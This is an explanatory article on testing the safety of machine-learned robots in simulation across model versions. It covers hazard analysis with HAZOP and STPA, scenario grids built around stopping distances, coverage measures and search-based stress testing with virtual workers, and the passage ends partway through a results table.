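# Hazard-Driven Simulation Testing of AI-Enabled Robots Across Model Versions

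## Robots with learned models and the case for testing in simulation

Hazard-driven simulation testing checks whether a robot is safe around people before it works near them. Engineers start from a list of ways the robot could hurt someone, build those situations in a simulator, and run the robot's own software in them to see what it does. They repeat the tests when the software changes. The method matters most for robots that depend on machine learning, because every retraining produces software that nobody has tested yet.

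A mobile robot may be driving down a warehouse aisle when a person steps out from behind a shelf into its path. The shelf hides the person from the robot's sensors until then, so whether anyone gets hurt depends on how quickly the software recognises a person and how hard the robot brakes.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A conventional industrial robot, such as one that welds car doors, repeats motions that a programmer specified. If its program contains a rule that stops the arm whenever the work cell's gate opens, an engineer can find the rule, read it, and confirm that it is unchanged after an update. Large control programs have side effects too, but engineers can at least read the code.

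A learned policy has no such text. The policy is a model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into robot actions. Its behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. No single weight is the rule "stop for people". Retraining changes the weights together, so an engineer who retrains the warehouse robot because it hesitates on shiny floors may get a robot that crosses them well but brakes later at shelf ends. In practice, she can't discover this by comparing the old and new weights, so she has to run the robot.

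A change in perception alone can cause the same problem. Suppose programmers wrote the driving rules by hand, including one that halts the robot when a person is within 1.5 metres, and only the person detector is a trained network. If a new detector misses people in dark coats, the rule will not trigger for them, even though it has not changed.

John Keilman, reporting from a robotics trade show in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, contrasted "deterministic" industrial machines with "probabilistic" humanoids that run on AI. This distinction is roughly right but can mislead, because many trained networks always return the same output for the same input. They differ from conventional industrial machines because nobody can list in advance which inputs lead to which outputs, and the output for a given input can change with the next set of weights.

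A small increase in reaction time can cause a collision, as an example with invented numbers shows. The robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and the person steps out 2.0 metres ahead and freezes. If the software needs 0.3 seconds to react, the robot travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, and stops 0.8 metres short of the person. If a retrained detector raises the reaction time to 0.9 seconds, the robot travels 1.35 metres before braking and would need 2.1 metres in total to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.55 metres per second. A detector could get slower in this situation while its average accuracy went up.

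Testers attach every result to a model version, meaning one fixed set of weights together with the code and settings it runs with. They do this because a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### Hazards, harm and the terms of a test

The vocabulary comes partly from machine safety and partly from software testing. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A robot arm that moves within a person's reach is a hazard even if it never touches anyone. Harm is the injury itself, such as a bruised hand, though the entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, also includes damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a robot vacuum cleaner that often bumps ankles may pose less risk than a heavy transport robot that rarely hits anyone.

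A risk assessment is the documented process of identifying hazards, estimating the severity and likelihood of harm, and deciding which risks the manufacturer must reduce. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of the general standard ISO 12100, follows this order but excludes damage to property and the environment. For the warehouse robot, one entry might record that the robot could strike a person who emerges from behind a shelf, possibly fracturing their leg, and that this is likely enough to need action. Under European law, the assessment should also cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees, which for a learned model would include planned retraining.

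The action is often a safety function. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines this as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Examples include a laser scanner that cuts the motor when something comes too close and a learned person detector that the robot relies on to stop.

A scenario describes a course of events for the robot and its surroundings, such as the robot driving along the aisle and a person stepping out. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, for instance a robot speed of 1.5 metres per second and a person who appears at 2.0 metres, so that a simulator can run it. The system under test is the software and models whose behaviour the testers are judging. It excludes the simulated shelf, floor and person.

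In a closed-loop run, the robot's actions change what it senses next. If the simulated robot brakes early, its camera stays further from the person, who then appears smaller in the following images. Log replay instead feeds recorded sensor data to the model. This is useful for checking whether a detector finds the person in a recording, but the recorded data does not change if the model brakes. Testing for collisions therefore requires a closed-loop run.

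A pass criterion is a rule for judging from a run's record whether the robot behaved safely. In the aisle example, the rule might require the robot to stop at least 0.5 metres from the person. The version that reacts in 0.3 seconds passes under that rule, and the slower one fails. Testers also call such a rule an oracle. A good one can be hard to find because a robot may acceptably avoid a person by stopping, slowing down or driving around them.

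A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to check whether something that worked has stopped working. Rerunning the aisle scenario on the retrained robot is an example.

In a 2026 review discussed below, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues use a restaurant robot to show how these pieces combine into a single test case. Before the test, the robot is localised in the kitchen with its map loaded. The input is a command to drive to Table 3. The expected behaviour is a collision-free drive, around any obstacles that appear, at no more than 0.8 metres per second. Afterwards, the robot must be standing within 0.3 metres of the table and have reported that it is done. This description is specific enough for another tester to run the same test.

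### Why physical trials do not suffice

Physical tests remain necessary, because a simulator never matches the real floor, sensors and motors exactly. The first problem with using them as the main source of evidence is danger, since the situations that most need testing are those in which the robot might hit somebody. Keilman reports that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds, and quotes Michele Silva, a safety engineer, as saying that if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you". Testers can put a padded dummy behind the shelf, but it does not flinch or step back, and the robot may still wreck itself or the shelf.

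*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos et al., 2025) reports on work with ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, and describes physical trials as costly, slow and unable to cover the variety of real sites. A simulator can reset the aisle in moments and, given enough computers, run tests in many aisles at once.

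Accidents are also rare, a problem researchers have worked out most fully for self-driving cars. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) puts the human accident rate, which such cars should beat, at roughly 1.5 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven four million test miles by the time of *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017). At the human rate, that distance would produce 0.06 accidents on average, so driving it without an accident is almost no evidence of whether the car is better or worse than a human driver. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.5 per 100 million, a company would need about 200 million miles without an accident (the usual rule divides three by the rate). The same calculation applies to warehouse robots, with different accident rates.

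Retraining makes this worse, because the calculation assumes that the same model drives all the miles. If the company replaces the model after ten million miles, it can count those miles toward the new version only by assuming that the new version behaves like the old one, which is what it wanted to find out.

Simulated miles cost less than road miles, but most of them are still wasted if the driving is random. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of rare safety-critical events and driving situations that vary in a great many dimensions. Both remain in a faithful simulation. Suppose that somebody steps out dangerously close to the warehouse robot once in 10,000 passes of a shelf end, and that the policy fails in one such encounter out of 50. Random simulated driving then needs 500,000 passes, on average, to find each failure, and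 in nearly all of them nobody steps out. If the tester starts every run with the person about to step out, finding a failure takes 50 runs on average.

Those 50 runs show how often the robot fails once someone steps out, but not how often people step out. To calculate the risk, the tester also needs an estimate of how often that happens from another source, such as observations in the warehouse. The shortcut is still the better option, provided that someone first picked the right situations to test, which is the purpose of a risk assessment.

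Khatiri and colleagues used a search program to generate difficult obstacle layouts for one experimental navigation algorithm, which completed 40.3% of its missions in them. A newer algorithm completed 71.2% in the same layouts, though the comparison somewhat favors it because the program had generated the layouts to make the older algorithm fail. The robotics company ANYbotics then used the framework for six months. Its engineers generated three sets of scenarios against the then-current release of its navigation software and ran the same sets on four candidates for the next version. Arranging that many identical encounters with a physical robot would be expensive for any team.

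### What robot developers do

Simulation was already common among robot developers by 2019, but many had difficulty using it for automated testing. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed robot developers in November 2019 and analysed 82 completed responses. Almost 85% had used simulation for testing. About 60% of those, or 42 people, had also tried to use it in automated testing, in which a server runs the tests after each software change, and 33 of them reported difficulties. One team had to plug a physical display into its server before the simulator would run.

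Of the 82 respondents, 28 had at some point decided against simulation for a project. Fifteen of them cited lack of time or resources, and fifteen cited lack of realism. Afzal and colleagues sorted the complaints into ten challenges, including building scenarios by hand, the cost of computing, and runs that gave different results when repeated. The respondents came from robotics forums, social media and two Carnegie Mellon mailing lists, and people who dislike simulators may well have skipped a survey about them, so 85% is probably too high for the field as a whole. The survey is also seven years old, and simulators have improved since.

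It is less clear that practice has. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and compared them with the international standards for software testing. They counted 43 papers on simulation-based testing, 13 on real-world testing and 16 on scenario testing. They found no robotics papers on some standard techniques, including boundary value analysis, in which a tester picks values just inside and just outside a limit. An obvious use would be to place a person slightly nearer and slightly further away than the robot's stopping distance. They describe field testing as often ad hoc, with difficult cases drawn from developers' experience and no clear criterion for when a robot has been tested enough.

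The review groups the open problems into five categories: the gap between simulation and reality, missing standards, weak automation, poor reproducibility and scalability, and the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour. Several of these match the complaints of 2019, but the review cites earlier work by Afzal's group for some of them, so the match is weaker evidence of stagnation than an independent finding would be. The counts also need careful interpretation, because they measure what researchers publish and include 49 papers that the reviewers added by hand, partly to fill gaps left by their database search.

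Code is more direct evidence of what people do. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) examined 141 public repositories of robot control software and found signs of simulation-based testing in 78, counting any that had a file that launches a simulator. Most of these projects relied on somebody starting the simulation by hand and watching the robot on a screen. Only one supplied predefined test scenarios, which were a circle, a figure of eight and a straight line, and the study found no explicit pass criteria. Nearly all of the controllers were conventional, only one used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and companies may test more carefully in private. Still, watching a screen is a poor way to notice that a retrained robot reacts 0.6 seconds later than the previous version, because the viewer has to compare the two from memory.

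### The workflow

A systematic alternative has seven steps, each meant to answer a question. Engineers rarely go through them just once and in order. If they discover a danger in the second step, they should add it to the risk assessment, and if they find a mismatch in the sixth, they have to go back and repair the simulator.

1. Turn the risk assessment into concrete scenarios. In which situations could this robot hurt someone?
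2. Search for dangerous scenarios beyond the assessment. Which situations did the people who wrote it fail to think of?
3. Set up the simulated test and fix the pass criteria before running it. What counts as a failure?
4. Make the runs repeatable. If the result changes, did the robot change, or only the run?
5. Run the same scenarios on the old and the new model version. What did the old version handle safely that the new one does not?
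6. Check a selection of results against the physical robot. Does the robot on the warehouse floor behave as the simulated one did?
7. Decide on release and keep the evidence. Is this version safe enough to work near people, and could an outsider check the reasoning later?

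## From a risk assessment to scenarios a simulator can run

The warehouse robot's risk assessment has a single sentence about colliding with a person who emerges from behind a shelf, which is not enough detail for a simulator to run. An engineer first has to choose where the shelf stands, how fast the robot drives, how far from the robot the person appears and how fast they walk. She also needs a reason for each value, because otherwise the tests cover only the situations that were easiest to build.

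### Finding the hazards

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries of the 1970s. Analysts take something the design should do and combine it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". In a chemical plant, "flow" combined with "reverse" means the product runs backwards through the pipe. The analysts then write down what could cause this, what would follow and how to prevent it.

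*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the guide words to diagrams of how a person and a robot work together. One example is a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. One condition assumed in the design is that the frame is in front of the patient before they start. Applying "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the frame is out of place, and may fall. Standing up has nine such conditions and six guide words apply to each, so the analyst has 54 deviations to consider.

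In the warehouse aisle, the analyst could examine the stop command that the software sends when it detects a person. A tester can stage all three deviations from it, in which the robot never brakes ("no"), brakes too late ("late"), or brakes too gently ("less").

Guiochet's group tried the method on three robots and needed less than half a month of one person's work for each. Two of the robots were similar mobile bases with an arm, and both shared a factory floor with people. One analyst considered 1,694 deviations and found a meaningful interpretation for 45%, while another considered 2,520 and found one for only 6%. They ended with 21 and 28 hazards respectively. The judgement of single deviations therefore seems to depend heavily on the analyst, but the final list of hazards seems to depend less on who does the analysis, probably because many deviations lead to the same hazard.

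For the walking frame, the method found all six hazards that an earlier workshop had identified, and ten more. The group was evaluating its own method, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. Guiochet also concedes that no single technique finds every hazard, and that his tables leave out conditions such as lighting. That is a serious gap for a robot with a camera, because its stop command may come too late in a dim aisle.

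System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is better at finding such causes. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first define the losses and hazards. Next they diagram who or what controls the system and what feedback each controller receives, and look for control actions that could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might occur.

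*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook on the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the robot's brake command, they give four different scenarios:

| Brake command | What happens in the aisle | What the scenario needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The robot keeps driving toward the person | A person who is hard to detect |
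| Given, but causes a hazard | The robot brakes hard and drops its load on someone | A tall load and a person beside it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts braking after it has used up the distance | A person who appears at close range |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The robot speeds up again when a shelf post briefly hides the person | A person who disappears from view for a moment |

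Testers can easily forget the second row because braking seems safe. A retrained model that brakes more readily could do better in the other rows but worse in this one.

The search for causes then supplies the details. The robot may brake late because the aisle is dim, because the person's coat blends into the shelf, or because dust covers the lens. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, points out that analysts can write the resulting safety requirements in a testable form. For the aisle, a requirement might be that the robot starts braking within 0.3 seconds of a person becoming visible, in any lighting the warehouse has.

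Guiochet prefers HAZOP for human-robot interaction because STPA does not model the course of the interaction and represents users as "controllers", which he finds unclear. The methods complement each other, though, so a small team could use HAZOP to go through the whole task and reserve STPA for the few commands that can injure someone.

Learned policies make the last step of STPA harder. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for reinforcement learning, argues that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation for trained neural networks. A policy that turns camera images directly into wheel speeds may have no brake command. An analyst can still check whether the speed drops too late or rises again too soon, but she has no code to read to find out why, so her list of causes is a set of guesses to test in simulation.

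### From words to numbers

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed three levels of detail that testers now use widely. A functional scenario describes events in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. *SceML* (2021) illustrates them with a car that turns right while a bicycle crosses the street. At the logical level, the car drives at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and the bicycle at 0.8 to 1.2. One concrete scenario within those ranges has the car at 1.3 and the bicycle at 1.0.

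In the functional scenario for the warehouse, a person steps out from behind a shelf and walks toward the approaching robot. Anyone who works there can read it and point out missing cases, such as a person coming out backwards while pulling a pallet truck. In the logical scenario, the robot drives at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second and the person appears 1.5 to 4 metres away.

Even a concrete scenario can leave some behavior unspecified. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix attributes, such as a starting speed, from those that fix whole trajectories. If a file gives only the person's starting position and speed, the simulated person might still step back when the robot comes close. With a fixed trajectory, the person keeps walking regardless of what the robot does. In the example below, the person walks straight ahead at constant speed.

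Engineers can write scenarios as ordinary code, but such scripts are hard to move from one simulator to another. A scenario language solves this by describing the events separately from the simulator that runs them. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (Pasch, Mirus and colleagues, 2024) adapts OpenSCENARIO 2, a language from the car industry, for robots. In one of its scenario files, which is similar to the aisle example, a small robot drives through a maze, and a box appears in its path when the robot comes within 0.4 metres of a chosen point. The trigger uses the robot's true position from the simulator, so an error in the robot's own position estimate can't delay the box.

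A file can also contain lists of values, and a tool then writes one concrete scenario for each combination. Pasch and colleagues varied two kinds of laser-scanner fault over eight levels each and got 64 scenarios. They suggest varying how close the box appears to find the shortest notice the robot can handle, but did not run that experiment. They ran a related scenario, in which one robot drives into another's path, in simulation and then, with few changes to the file, on two physical robots.

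### How much distance the robot needs

To choose useful distances, the tester needs to know the shortest distance at which a well-functioning robot can still stop in time. In this example, the person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second instead of freezing as they did in the first section. The robot again drives at 1.5 metres per second and reacts in 0.3 seconds, but its stronger brakes decelerate it at 3 metres per second squared.

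It then needs 0.5 seconds to brake, so 0.8 seconds pass between the person's appearance and standstill. The required distance is the sum of three parts:

- The person walks 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 metres.
- The robot drives 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 metres before it brakes.
- The robot drives 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.375 metres while it brakes.

The total is 2.105 metres, or about 2.1. At that distance the robot and the person meet just as the robot stops, which leaves no room for an outstretched arm or for errors in the measured positions. The separation distance in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, has the same three parts plus allowances for reach and position error. Its default walking speed is 1.6 metres per second, used when the person's actual speed isn't measured. A warehouse vehicle may fall under a different standard, so the tester should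 take the formula and allowances from the one that applies to her machine.

Assuming that the person walks directly at the robot is deliberately pessimistic, since most people who step out will cross the aisle. Under this assumption, the two approach each other at 3.1 metres per second, so every additional 0.1 seconds of the robot's reaction time adds 0.31 metres to the required distance.

The limit changes a lot with speed. The table shows the required distance for nine combinations, always with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and the same brakes:

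| | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.2 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 0.5 m/s | 0.57 m | 0.75 m | 0.94 m |
| Robot at 1.0 m/s | 0.97 m | 1.23 m | 1.48 m |
| Robot at 1.5 m/s | 1.47 m | 1.79 m | 2.11 m |

### 405 runs from one line

The tester can now fill in the grid with the three robot speeds and three walking speeds from the table. She picks 1.5, 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 4.0 metres for the distance at which the person first becomes visible. From the STPA causes, she adds three kinds of lighting (bright, dim, and glare from an open loading door) and three kinds of clothing (a high-visibility vest, grey overalls and a dark coat). This makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 405 concrete scenarios.

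She includes 2.0 and 2.2 metres because the result should change between them, at the 2.1-metre limit. At 2.0 metres and the highest speeds, even a robot that reacts on time touches the person while moving at about 0.2 metres per second. At 2.2 metres it stops with less than 0.1 metres to spare, so an extra delay of 0.03 seconds would cause a collision. It can tolerate an extra 0.29 seconds at 3.0 metres and 0.61 seconds at 4.0 metres. The distances therefore give a rough measure of reaction time, which later helps reveal a slower new model. If she had chosen round distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, an extra delay of a quarter of a second would not have turned any pass into a collision at the highest speeds.

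The values 2.0 and 2.2 are an example of the boundary value analysis mentioned earlier, but the grid does this properly for only one of the nine speed combinations. The 1.5-metre value is just above two other limits, but in all 135 runs with the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the person appears with more than half a metre to spare. A better grid would set the distances relative to each limit, for example 0.1 metres below it and 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.9 metres above it. Many more of the runs would then be informative, and the total would still be 405.

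In 27 of the 405 runs, a robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds can't stop before contact. The tester should keep these runs but report them separately, because they indicate that the robot drives past shelf ends too fast for its reaction time and brakes. Either slowing the robot to 1.0 metres per second or cutting its reaction time to 0.1 seconds would be just enough to prevent contact in all 27.

*Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes grids as computationally demanding and cites earlier work in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained. Adding one more parameter with three values here would bring the total to 1,215 runs, and the worst case might still lie between the chosen values. The next section describes programs that search for the worst case.

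### What to test first

A full risk assessment has dozens of lines, and few teams can do 405 runs for each. Car makers rank hazardous events by severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved can still prevent the harm). *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (Khatun, Wagner and colleagues) suggests combining hazardous events with HAZOP guide words and using a machine-learning model to assign the ratings. The paper presents this only as a concept and does not test it. A safety team would need good evidence that the ratings are reliable before using them to decide how thoroughly to test another learned model.

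Exposure is often the hardest factor to rate. Guiochet thinks likelihood is usually too complex or impossible to determine for new robots, so his tables rate only severity. A warehouse can measure part of the exposure by counting how often people step out from the ends of shelves.

A sensible rule is to use severity to decide whether a hazard gets scenarios, and exposure to decide how many. The shelf-end collision can break a leg and people step out every day, so it should get the full grid. Someone may stand on a ladder in the aisle only once a month, but a robot that knocks it over could kill them, so that scenario should stay on the list, perhaps with 30 runs.

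### Tracing each run back to its hazard

Each run needs a record of why it exists. In Guiochet's study of the walking frame, line 15 of the table for standing up describes a robot that starts to lift the patient although its battery is too low. The line refers to hazard HN6, in which the patient falls, and leads to a recommendation to calculate the worst-case power consumption beforehand. The documents refer to each other by number, so a reader can trace the link between a hazard and a recommendation in either direction.

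For the aisle, the chain would run from the hazard (a collision at a shelf end) to the unsafe action (braking too late), its suspected cause (a dark coat in dim light), the scenario file, the pass criterion, and the result for each model version. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar process for cars, an algorithm that identifies hazards, derives unsafe control actions and scenarios from them, and measures coverage.

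*Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation* (Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2021) stores one of these links, the one between a robot action and its checks, in a database that a program can read. After the robot picks up a cup, for example, the program checks that the cup is in the gripper and that the other objects on the table have not moved. An engineer who adds a new scene with the same action gets the same checks without needing to remember them.

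Such links are most useful when something changes. If the warehouse raises the robot's top speed to 2.0 metres per second, the required distance grows from 2.1 to 2.8 metres. The test values 2.0 and 2.2, chosen to lie on either side of the limit, then both fall below it. Without a record of why the tester chose them, the next engineer will probably leave them unchanged.

### Measuring what remains untested

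Many teams measure progress by the share of written requirements that have a test. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) explains that this can miss situations the requirements leave out. If nobody wrote a requirement for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, the tests can cover every requirement without testing that manoeuvre. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute doesn't help either, because the code may have no part that handles the manoeuvre.

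Situation coverage starts from the robot's surroundings instead. The tester lists the situations the robot could meet and counts how many of them the tests have produced. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes also counting how often each situation occurred, which would reveal a test set that repeats one easy case many times.

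A coverage figure is almost meaningless without the list of situations it refers to. The 405 runs cover 100% of the situations in their grid. If the tester adds posture (standing or crouching), the number of people (one or two) and the floor (matt or shiny), the list grows eightfold to 3,240 situations, and the same runs cover 12.5% of it. The robot is as safe as before, but the tester now knows that she has never tested it with a crouching person.

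Researchers have used situation coverage less than its alternatives. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found requirements coverage in twelve, scenario coverage in eight and situation coverage in six. The 2019 case study also noted that very little empirical work had evaluated whether situation coverage helps find more faults. The measure is useful for showing which situations haven't been tested, but a high score is weak evidence of safety.

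### Hazards that start with a wrong belief

In the 405 runs, the person is modelled as a moving obstacle, but a real worker may step out because they think the robot has stopped. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, from the University of Warwick, extends STPA to such cases. It uses a prototype self-driving vehicle with a safety driver who should take over when necessary.

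In one unsafe action from the study, the driver fails to brake when entering a zone with a lower speed limit while the automation is off. The analysts first identify a belief that would make this seem reasonable to the driver, namely that the automation is on and will slow the vehicle. They then ask why the driver would believe this (the driver relies on the dashboard indicator) and what could mislead them (the indicator is wrong). To stage the situation, engineers switch the indicator on while the automation is off and the vehicle is travelling at 50 mph, 50 metres before a 30 mph sign. The driver passes if they do not believe the automation is on.

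The same steps work for the warehouse. The robot's status light shows "paused" while the robot is driving, and a worker who trusts the light steps into the aisle.

The Warwick team generated 635 scenarios this way, including 276 about the brake pedal and 124 about the steering wheel. They also extended a scenario language so that a file can describe conditions inside the vehicle, such as a false indicator. The method can therefore produce many traceable scenarios for a real project. The paper mentions tests in simulation and in the real world but reports no results from them, so it is still unclear whether these scenarios uncover more problems than others. The pass criteria are also hard to apply because log files don't record beliefs. The tester would have to ask the driver or infer the belief from the driver's actions. A purely simulated worker has no beliefs, so simulation can show only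 how the robot responds once the worker has stepped out.

### Where the translation goes wrong

Some hazards never become a scenario. A tester can find them by checking the risk assessment line by line for entries without a linked run. Not every entry needs a run. For example, a navigation simulator is of little use for assessing electric shock. Such an entry should name the inspection or physical test that covers it, because a blank field could mean either "tested elsewhere" or "forgotten".

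Other scenarios have ranges that someone chose for convenience. Suppose the simulator's standard pedestrian walks at no more than 1.2 metres per second, and the tester adopts this as her maximum. With the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the required distance is 1.79 metres, so every run at 2.0 metres should pass. But in the real warehouse, a person hurrying at 1.6 metres per second would collide with the moving robot. The tester should record why she chose both ends of each range, and the simulator's default setting is not a good reason.

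A pass criterion can also measure something other than the harm. In the scenario file by Pasch and colleagues, the run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal within 120 seconds, and nothing checks for contact with the box. This is fine for demonstrating a tool, but if a tester replaced the box with a person and kept the rule, a robot that brushed against the person and still arrived on time would pass.

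*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes listing everything worth protecting, then how each item could be exposed to harm, and then the events that could cause that harm. Engineers would use these hazard scenarios to generate simulated scenes for training the robot's models. In the paper's example, a humanoid in a kindergarten puts a can on a table. If the can stands 2 centimetres from the edge and a child bumps into the table, it might fall on another child. A local rule therefore requires a distance of at least 10 centimetres, and the simulated scenes are labelled "safe placement" or "edge violation" accordingly.

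The label records a distance, not whether the can would fall. A tall can on a wobbly table may fall even at 12 centimetres, but a model trained on these labels would learn that the placement is safe. Simulating the bump and checking whether the can falls would test the rule itself. Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose the pipeline and work through the example, but they don't run an experiment. A team that adopts the pipeline should keep some of the generated scenes out of training, since a model's success on scenes it has already seen is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

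Learned models bring further hazards that are not on classical checklists, such as misread instructions. Suppose a worker tells the robot to "take the ladder to bay four" while a colleague is standing on it. The guide word "other than" could prompt an analyst to consider that the robot might do something unintended, but it doesn't specify which of the many possible misreadings to test. She can keep the scene the same, with the colleague on the ladder, and vary the wording of the instruction. She derives the pass criterion from the harm, so the robot must not move the ladder while anyone is on it.

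Another is an unfamiliar object. A detector trained mostly on fully visible people may classify a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard as a box. The tester can add this as a fourth kind of clothing, which raises the grid to 540 runs, but only if she thinks of it. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) argue that STPA can generate many scenarios, but only a small portion are rare cases at the edge of normal operation. They also point out that an obstacle in one place may be dangerous only if other obstacles are in particular places, a combination that few people would write down. ISO 21448, a car safety standard, distinguishes such unknown unsafe scenarios from known ones and requires developers to look for them too.

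## Searching for dangerous scenarios that the risk assessment missed

One way to find such unknown scenarios is to let a program choose the tests. In the 405 runs of the last section, the person always walks straight ahead at a constant speed, because the tester wrote the scenario that way. A real worker might stop halfway, turn back for a forgotten scanner or lean out to look down the aisle. A grid that included every such movement would be far too large to run. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to decide what to try next.

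### How a search works

A generator proposes a behaviour for the people or objects around the robot, and the simulator runs it with the robot's own software. A formula then calculates a risk score from the record of the run. The generator uses this score to look for a behaviour with a higher score, and the cycle repeats until the search finds a failure or runs out of time.

Here is how a search might go in the aisle, using invented numbers. In the first run, the person steps out 3.0 metres ahead and the robot stops with 0.9 metres to spare. In the second, the person pauses for half a second behind a shelf post, and the robot loses sight of them, speeds up again and stops with 0.4 metres to spare. This run scores higher, so the generator tries longer pauses, and after a pause of 0.8 seconds the robot hits the person. A random generator might also have tried a pause, but the higher score would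 not have led it to try longer ones.

The score has to distinguish between safe runs. If it recorded only whether a collision happened, the runs with 0.9 and 0.4 metres to spare would score the same, and the generator would have nothing to guide its search until the first collision.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning for this search. The learning algorithm controls the robot's surroundings and is rewarded for causing failures, while the robot's own policy stays fixed. Researchers applied the method to aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars before others tried it on industrial robots. The obstacle layouts at ANYbotics also came from a search, run by a test generator called Surrealist.

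### A virtual worker in a robot cell

In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated industrial cell. A robot arm on a U-shaped table moves parts from one side to the other. Workers can approach through a zone monitored by a laser scanner or through a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. Fences block all other access. Either device stops the arm after a short delay. In the correct design, nobody can reach the arm before it stops.

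The researchers then made three faulty versions of the cell. In the first, the scanner's zone is too narrow, so a worker who leans in at the right spot can touch the moving arm. In the second, the arm's elbow sticks out into the maintenance bay behind the light curtain. In the third, a piece of fence is missing, so a worker can lean over the edge of the scanner's zone and reach around the remaining fence.

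The virtual worker has five walking moves (forward, and turns of 45 or 90 degrees to either side) and six upper-body postures, which makes 30 combined motions. Each motion lasts 0.2 seconds and an episode has eight of them, so there are 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible episodes, of which the search could try 200. Simulating arm movements would have made the number larger, so the program instead checks at each moment whether the robot is within the worker's reach.

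The generator was Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree whose root is the starting situation and whose branches are the worker's possible motions, each leading to a new situation with its own branches. In each episode, the algorithm follows existing branches, adds a new one and chooses the remaining motions at random. It then uses the episode's reward to update the average reward of every branch on the path.

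To choose between a promising branch and a neglected one, it uses a rule that Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, spell out. The algorithm picks the motion with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(visits to this situation ÷ times it chose this motion),

where c is a constant that the tester sets. Suppose c is 0.2 and the search has been in a situation 16 times. It has tried leaning forward nine times, with an average reward of 0.8, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × √(16/9) = 1.07. It has tried turning left only once, with a reward of 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.2 × √16 = 1.30. It therefore turns left next, even though leaning forward has worked better so far.

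The reward in the 2020 study is based on a safety score, (d² + 1)·e^(−v), where d is the distance between worker and robot and v is the speed of the robot's fastest joint. With d in metres and v in metres per second, the score is (2² + 1) × e^(−0.5) = 3.03 when a worker stands 2 metres from an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. At 0.3 metres from an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second, it is (0.3² + 1) × e^(−1.5) = 0.24. Higher scores mean safer situations, so to reward dangerous ones, the algorithm receives the inverse of the score after each motion, which is 0.33 in the first example and 4.11 in the second. If the episode ends without contact, the algorithm also receives the last safety score as a penalty.

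Huck and colleagues ran each method ten times on each cell. One version of the tree search always started from the initial situation, while the other committed to the most promising motion after a number of episodes and continued from there. The table shows how many of the ten runs found the flaw and, in brackets, the average number of episodes, counting a failed run as 200.

| Method | Narrow scanner zone | Protruding elbow | Missing fence |
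|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3 of 10 (166.8) | 3 of 10 (150.4) | 8 of 10 (81.1) |
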